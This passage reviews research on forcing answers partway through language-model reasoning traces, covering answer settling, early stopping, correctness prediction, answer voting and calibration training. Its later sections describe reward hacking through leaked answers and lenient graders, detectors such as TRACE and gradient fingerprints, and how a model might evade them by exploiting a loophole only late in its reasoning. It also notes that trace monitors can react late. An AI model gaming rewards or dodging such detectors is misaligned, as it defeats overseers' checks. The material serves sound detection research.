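Answers stabilize much later in the four- and six-digit addition problems tested in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The study used models from three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and forced an answer after each heading, sentence or step of the calculation. It tested each model on its own traces and those of the other two.

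In traces that ended correctly, the models could often give the right sum from the question alone. Forced answers became much less accurate after the first few steps, stayed poor or unstable through most of the trace, and recovered near the end. Across all traces, including those that ended wrong, the forced answer was correct from the halfway point onwards in 0–18.8% of cases, depending on which version wrote the trace and which one read it. The range was 0–44.4% from 80% of the way through, and 40.0–84.4% at the end.

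A model interrupted after adding three of six columns may reply with a partial result, even if it would usually reach the right sum by continuing. The dip in the middle therefore probably does not mean that the models forgot the sum. The study's criterion is also stricter than those in the other settling studies, because the stable answer has to be correct.

These results limit what an early reading can show. The right sum was available before the model wrote anything, but it was not stable. Someone who checked the answer only at the bare question and at the end of the trace would conclude that the text made no difference.

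### The value of reasoning after the answer settles

If the text after the answer settles is redundant, stopping there should not reduce accuracy. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on 387 questions, almost all from GSM8K and chosen to cover a range of difficulty, so that the model solves only about half. At each paragraph break, Vitenko forced the model to give a short answer in an answer box. The answer counted as settled once four in a row agreed, which typically happened after about 540 tokens. The rule did not use the correct answer or any later text.

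The model continued from that exact point in several ways. One used VERS, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at paragraph breaks to make the model less likely to start another check.

| What happens after the answer settles | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| Close the reasoning block and let the model write its answer | 49.4% | 0 |
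| Continue reasoning normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Continue reasoning with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |

Returning the settled answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model continue (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 17.8). So an answer that had stayed the same four times in a row was often wrong, and the model often corrected it later.

But the model recovered about 10 of the 13.7 points when it stopped reasoning and wrote its answer in the normal way. A written answer leaves room for a few lines of working, while the forced answer went straight into the box. Most of the loss therefore came from the short answer format, and the remaining reasoning added 3.9 points (0.5 to 7.3). It added 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. The format matters for the other studies too, since nearly all their measurements of stability use similarly short forced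 answers.

The model used 2,388 tokens for those 3.9 points, and the VERS result suggests that far fewer could have been enough. With a quarter of the tokens, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, although the interval for the change, from −3.2 to +2.7, doesn't rule out a real loss. On competition problems, the same method lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every model size. Some of the text after the answer settles is evidently unnecessary, but hard questions seem to need more of it.

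Useful checks are rare and difficult to pick out in advance. In 1,000 other traces on MATH questions, Vitenko found that only 1.8% of passages beginning with an expression of doubt changed the forced answer from wrong to right, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. A probe predicted fairly well whether a useful check was about to start, with an AUC of .84. Yet the model was no more accurate when Vitenko switched VERS off at the places the probe picked out than when VERS was off at random places.

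### Stopping without hindsight

The number of tokens after the last switch is how many could be saved by stopping there if we knew the answer would not switch again, but a stopping rule has to decide without knowing that.

An answer can look settled in hindsight even if it never became less likely to change. In the last tenth of the grid-world traces, the preferred move still had a 1.9% chance of changing by the next checkpoint. Suppose the chance were 1.9% at every checkpoint in a trace with 77 of them, about the average in that study. Half of all such traces would have no switch in the last 36 checkpoints, so the median trace would seem to settle just after its midpoint, even though the risk of a switch was constant throughout. In the real traces, the risk fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last, so the preference did become firmer, but the median settling point alone would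 not have shown that.

Practical stopping rules still save many tokens, though they usually lower accuracy somewhat. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when their probe is confident saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. In their more detailed results for R1, stopping early saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA Diamond, and kept 97% of the original accuracy on each. These savings depend on the confidence threshold, which was 95% for MMLU-Redux and 80% for GPQA Diamond.

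Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the forced answer had reached its final value. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first positive prediction saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five positive predictions in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the same probe saved only 6% of tokens, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

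Accuracy can fall steeply as early stopping saves more tokens. With a probe that Datta and colleagues trained on all four of their tasks, stopping Qwen3-4B early saved 502 tokens per numeric question and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Saving 861 tokens, roughly the number that followed the last raw switch in traces whose answer changed, lowered it by 7.7 points, and saving 1,048 lowered it by 19.2. On multiple-choice questions, saving 533 tokens lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Like the rules in the previous section, these stopping rules save tokens but do not raise accuracy.

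### Reading the trace as an account of the decision

The settling studies give good reason to doubt that a reasoning trace shows when the model settled on its answer. The sentence stating a decision may come hundreds of tokens after the forced answer has stopped changing, and a model may write that it needs to recall a fact when its answer is already predictable. A monitor that waits for a stated conclusion can therefore react late, and an activation probe may give earlier warning. Arguments that appear only after an answer has taken a stable lead also cannot have caused that initial lead, which must come from the question, the earlier text or the model's processing of them.

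The later arguments may still be real checks, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. In the MATH traces, Vitenko found that the forced answer was already right before 42.6% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, and it stayed right in 97% of those cases. Real checking and text that only looks like checking could both produce this result. Telling them apart requires cases that contain a mistake, to see whether the check catches it.

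An answer that stays stable over the text a model wrote can still change if that text is different. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct. When the eventual move had a probability below .7, the forced answer always switched to the suggested one. Even at .95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of all cases.

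Information that a probe can read from the activations may not control the decision. Okcu and colleagues could use the activations at the last few reasoning tokens to predict how decided the agent was. But when they pushed those activations in the direction associated with a particular move, the agent chose that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations with those from another decision worked better, at 20.8%. A probe's early success is therefore stronger evidence that the outcome is predictable than that the model has stored a finished decision in the activations being probed.

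Removing one sentence at a time can make text look less important than it is. The addition study blocked the model from using selected sentences as it continued. At the final training stage, blocking the sentence that applied a carry disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the one that produced the carry reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair reduced it to 78.6%. Either sentence may be dispensable on its own because the model can recover the carry from the other.

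To show that the remaining text makes no difference to the answer, an evaluator has to find that nearly all continuations from the same point reach the same answer as the forced one. Scalena and colleagues caution that even then, the remaining text may serve other purposes, such as supporting later turns of a conversation.

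## What the path adds to benchmark scoring

Measuring a path of answer probabilities takes more compute than scoring a benchmark. To be worth measuring in practice, the path should do better than signals that need less compute, such as the model's final confidence, the length of the trace or a majority vote. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call it "an open question" whether their framework will bring practical gains. Earlier sections covered the use of paths to stop early and to correct pass@k. Researchers have also used paths, or parts of them, to predict errors, choose answers, detect cheating, compare models with human judgments and train models.

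### Predicting whether an answer is right

*STEP* predicts correctness from forced answers along a single trace. After each line of reasoning, the method adds "Final Answer:" and reads the probability of each option letter. Let qᵢ be the probability, after line i, of the answer the model eventually gives, and let T be the number of lines. The simplest score is the average of all the qᵢ. Another version gives later lines more weight:

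score = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(βi/T)

If the numbers in the running example came from forced answers, the plain average over checkpoints 1 to 5 would be .57 for trace A and .68 for trace B. With β = 5, the scores would rise to .84 and .86, because the last checkpoint gets 64% of the weight.

The next table shows AUCs for two models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. "Share of lines", a cruder path measure, is the fraction of lines after which the eventual answer is in the lead.

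| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: token entropy | Share of lines | Weighted score | Llama-3-8B: token entropy | Share of lines | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | .54 | .71 | .76 | .50 | .78 | .82 |
| CommonsenseQA | .57 | .73 | .77 | .49 | .77 | .82 |
| Belebele | .55 | .79 | .84 | .54 | .87 | .92 |
| ARC-Challenge | .59 | .65 | .78 | .49 | .85 | .89 |

The path measures easily beat token entropy, but that is a weak baseline because it mostly reflects the wording of the trace. A stronger baseline would be q_T, the answer's probability after the last line, which takes one reading instead of T. The paper doesn't include it, but another of its results suggests that q_T would do nearly as well as the path measures. With a very large β, the score is q_T, and the AUC for Llama rose as β increased, then levelled off at a β of about 5 to 10.

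The rest of the path may matter more for reasoning models. The traces here typically had fewer than ten lines. In the much longer traces that Ballon and colleagues studied, final confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, but confidence earlier in the trace differed.

All these AUCs compare answers to different questions, so a score can do well just by being low on hard questions. Such a score is useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but a high AUC doesn't show that it can be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

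The model's internal activations might predict errors even earlier. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations as it worked on 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted final correctness with an AUC of .84. Next-token entropy combined with prefix length reached .59 at best.

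Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, so the probe was probably using information about the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor based only on a problem's difficulty group would have an AUC of .77. The probe used more than the difficulty group, since its AUC was .77 among the easy problems and .72 among the hard ones. But a probe given only the question might have done equally well, and David did not test one.

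David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit. About 620 of the 1,500 answers were wrong. If unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probe may mostly have predicted which problems take Qwen3-8B more than 512 tokens.

### Choosing a better answer

An evaluator can have a model continue from several points in a trace and take the most common answer. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, generated one greedy trace per problem, cut it at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and let the model finish from each cut. Across seven open-weight models, using the most common answer instead of the original trace's answer raised accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 10 points on the 2025 AIME. Accuracy fell in two cases, by 3.3 and 6.7 points.

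Each competition has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. Part of the gain may come from a larger token allowance. The original trace was limited to 8,192 tokens, but each continuation could add another 8,192, so a model that ran out of tokens the first time could finish from a later cut.

The method also uses far more compute than its baseline of one response. With 20 evenly spaced cuts, the continuations take about as many tokens as ten complete traces. A majority vote among ten traces would be a fairer baseline, and its votes would be independent, whereas continuations of one trace all include its early mistakes. Hammoud and colleagues compare their method only with the single answer, so the gains do not show that it beats voting with the same compute.

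In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) combine continuations with majority voting. They sample many traces, cut each one three-quarters of the way through and generate one new ending. An answer that appears in both the original and new endings gets a weight of 1, and an answer that appears in only one gets (½)ⁿ, where n is 1, 2 or 3. With n = 3, the method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting to get close to majority voting's best accuracy, across 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

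Some of this saving does not depend on whether the endings agree. With n = 1, the method is exactly an ordinary majority vote over the old and new endings together. Each new ending adds a vote but uses only about a quarter of the tokens in a full trace. Two votes then take 1.25 traces' worth of tokens instead of 2, which could reduce the token count to 63% at best if the new endings were as accurate as the old ones.

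For gpt-oss-120b on HMMT, another mathematics competition, the method needed 79% of majority voting's tokens with n = 1 and 46% with n = 3, so rewarding agreement helped. For a Ministral model on the 2025 AIME, it needed 25% with n = 1 and 27% with n = 3, so rewarding agreement didn't help. Using fewer tokens per vote can't fully explain the 25% either. The new endings must have been more accurate than the old ones, perhaps because the method gave more tokens to traces that had run out.

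The paper also has a theorem about questions with two possible answers. Let π be the share of traces that end correctly. Let r_C be the chance that a new ending repeats a correct answer, and r_W the chance that it repeats a wrong one. When the endings disagree, both answers get the same weight and cancel out. The correct answer therefore wins in the long run if

π r_C > (1 − π) r_W

For gpt-oss-120b on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems, the average rates were 66% and 22%. If those rates applied to a single question, the correct answer would need about 25% of the original votes to win.

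However, r_C, r_W and π cannot vary freely. If both endings are random draws from the same prefix under the same settings, a correct ending followed by a wrong one is as likely as a wrong ending followed by a correct one:

π(1 − r_C) = (1 − π)(1 − r_W)

Rearranging gives π r_C − (1 − π) r_W = 2π − 1. The left side is positive only when π is above ½, which is also when a majority vote succeeds. With two answers, the method can therefore recover a minority answer only if the old and new endings follow different distributions. That may happen to some extent here, because the position of the cut depends on the length of the original trace.

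With three or more answers, agreement can help even without such a difference. Suppose 40% of prefixes always lead to the correct answer, and the other 60% each lead to one wrong answer 75% of the time and to another 25% of the time. The more common wrong answer wins an ordinary vote by 45% to 40%. With n = 3, the correct answer scores higher, at .40 to .37.

Iwase and colleagues also tested agreement as a predictor of correctness among answers to the same question. In 15 of the 20 combinations, it had a higher AUC, usually around .7, than every other signal tested, including token confidence and the model's own rating of its answer. The comparison leaves out each answer's share of the vote. A common answer will often recur even if the prefix has no influence, so vote share might account for part of the result.

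Other comparisons with majority voting are also encouraging but narrow. *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) restarts a 14-billion-parameter model from a late point in a trace. On 100 MATH-500 problems, restarting was 5.2 points more accurate than majority voting with the same number of generated tokens (95% interval 0.8 to 9.8). A separate test found no clear difference in accuracy, and the restarts took 11% longer to run. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports higher accuracy than a majority vote over eight traces on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Its method continues from prefixes where the answer has settled and uses as many tokens as 3.1 to 5.0 complete traces.

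### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task. For example, a model that finds a leaked answer in its prompt may still write a plausible solution, so someone reading the trace may notice nothing wrong. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how early a shortened trace earns the reward. Its method, TRACE, cuts the trace at several points, forces the model to give answers at each, and plots the average reward against the share of the trace kept. The score is the area under this curve.

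Suppose an evaluator forces five answers at each of five points:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves the problem | 0 | 0 | .2 | .4 | 1 | .28 |
| Model uses a leaked answer | .6 | .8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .90 |
| Model solves an easy problem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives each interval an area equal to its width times the average of its two ends. For the leaked answer, the total is

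¼ (½ × .6 + .8 + 1 + 1 + ½ × 1) = .90

TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the average area for the same model before training. If that average were .40, TRACE would correctly flag the leaked answer but wrongly flag the easy problem.

To test the method, the researchers trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, they either disguised the correct answer as a problem number or had the grader accept any negative number. In programming, they either put a solution in the prompt or had the grader accept any program containing the word "else". In the tasks with leaked answers, they labelled a response a hack if it passed with the real hint but failed with a false one.

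The F1 score combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE had an F1 score close to 1 in mathematics, compared with about .7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces. In programming, TRACE scored about .6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the traces scored less than .1. Trace length could not be used instead, because it changed in similar ways during training whether or not the model was learning to hack.

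TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. When only about a quarter of the training problems had a leaked answer, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked another model how the groups differed. That model identified the problem number as the loophole.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Xinpeng Wang from the TRACE team, later reported less favourable results for TRACE. It compared TRACE with its own detector, which uses the gradients a response would produce in training. TRACE had an F1 of about 60% on multiple-choice logic questions and programming, and at most 53% early in mathematics training. The gradient detector scored about 80% on logic and programming, but it needed labels for a few example responses. F1 depends on how common hacks are. If 43% of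 responses were hacks, flagging every response would give an F1 of 60%.

False alarms are likely on any question the model can answer without much reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues caution that the method suits tasks that need reasoning, and that models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Extra checking also raises the score. If the model in the first row of the table doubled the length of its response by rechecking its correct answer, its area would rise from .28 to .64 without any hacking. The researchers suggest using clean questions to adjust the threshold. Comparing each response's score with the untrained model's score on the same question might also help, because both would be high on an easy question.

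A simpler version works without access to the reward. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trace a model needs before at least four of five forced answers match its own final answer. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 GSM8K problems with and without a line stating the answer. The model needed a median of 73% of the trace without that line and 3% with it, and the measure separated the two conditions with an AUC of .88. A measure of backtracking did no better than chance, with an AUC of .52. Some easy problems settled early in both conditions, so an early answer alone is not a sign of cheating.

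The hint stayed in the prompt when the researchers forced the answers, so the model could copy it. In the median hinted trace, the forced answers matched the final answer at every checkpoint. A single forced answer near the start might therefore detect this kind of hint almost as well as the whole curve, with a fraction of the compute.

### Questions with no single right answer

For some questions, people reasonably disagree, and the target is the distribution of their answers. Suppose 55 of 100 people choose one option, 40 choose another and 5 choose a third. A model starts with these same probabilities but ends its reasoning at .95, .05 and 0. Its top choice is the same, so its accuracy does not change, but its distribution is now .40 away from the human one in total variation distance. Falling entropy and early settling can be signs of overconfidence on such questions.

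Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven reasoning models on three datasets in which 100 people had judged each item. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers measured the probability each model gave each answer option before and after reasoning. In 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human distribution on average. On MNLI, accuracy fell for five of the seven models, so scoring only the top choice would not have shown the improvement.

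To find out whether the text or the model was responsible, the researchers had every model read every other model's traces. They then calculated how much of the variation in the results came from the text and how much from the model reading it. On MNLI, the shares after complete traces were:

| Measure | Text | Model reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Distance from the human distribution | 8.7% | 83.3% |
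| Ranking of the options | 13.1% | 71.1% |

The researchers conclude that the text determines the top choice, while the model's prior tendencies determine most of the ranking and of the distribution's shape. The text's effect on the top choice grew mostly late in the trace. It accounted for 4.3% of the variation in accuracy halfway through, 65.2% after nine-tenths and 99.5% at the end. The researchers suggest that this happens because traces often end by stating an answer, which fits Garcia's finding that models tend to follow the last line.

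These percentages describe differences between dataset averages. After the models read their own traces, their average distance from the human distribution on MNLI ranged only from .072 to .083, so the model accounts for most of a small difference. The text could also change the probabilities on individual items in ways that cancel out in the average.

A useful baseline would be to run each model many times and count how often it gives each final answer. A single trace usually supports one conclusion, so human disagreement may correspond more closely to differences between traces than to the probabilities that other answers still have at the end of a single trace.

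### Training on intermediate answers

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, use forced answers in training. At several points in each trace, they sample forced answers and record the share that are correct. A small probe also predicts this share from the model's activations. The model earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus a bonus:

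bonus = λ × (average prediction where at least half the forced answers are correct − average prediction elsewhere)

The number λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the shares of correct answers at four points are .2, .4, .8 and 1, and the probe predicts .3, .4, .7 and .9. The probe's predictions average .35 over the first two points and .80 over the last two, so the difference is .80 − .35 = .45.

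The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 61.8%, compared with 62.1% for a model trained only on final answers. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for the other model. Both models used the same kind of probe, so the bonus seems to have made confidence more reliable with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the gap on AMC, one of the five benchmarks, grew from 4.5 to 7.0 points.

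A metric can stop measuring what it did before once it becomes a training target. In the bonus above, an average over no points counts as zero. If the forced answers are correct from the start and the probe always predicts .9, the difference is .90, twice that of the trace in the example. A model could therefore get a larger bonus by stating its answer in the first line and reasoning afterwards. Rewarding early settling or few switches would create a similar incentive and also discourage useful checks.

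Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect the same problem if developers penalise high TRACE scores. A model might learn to use the loophole only at the end of its reasoning, which would lower the score without stopping the hacking. They have not tested this, but a similar failure occurred with *TRACE* (2026), an unrelated method with the same name that scores the structure of a written argument. When that score was the only reward, the model's output shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. Adding a reward for length produced well-structured text that was factually irrelevant. Only combining the structure score with a reward for correct answers reduced both problems.
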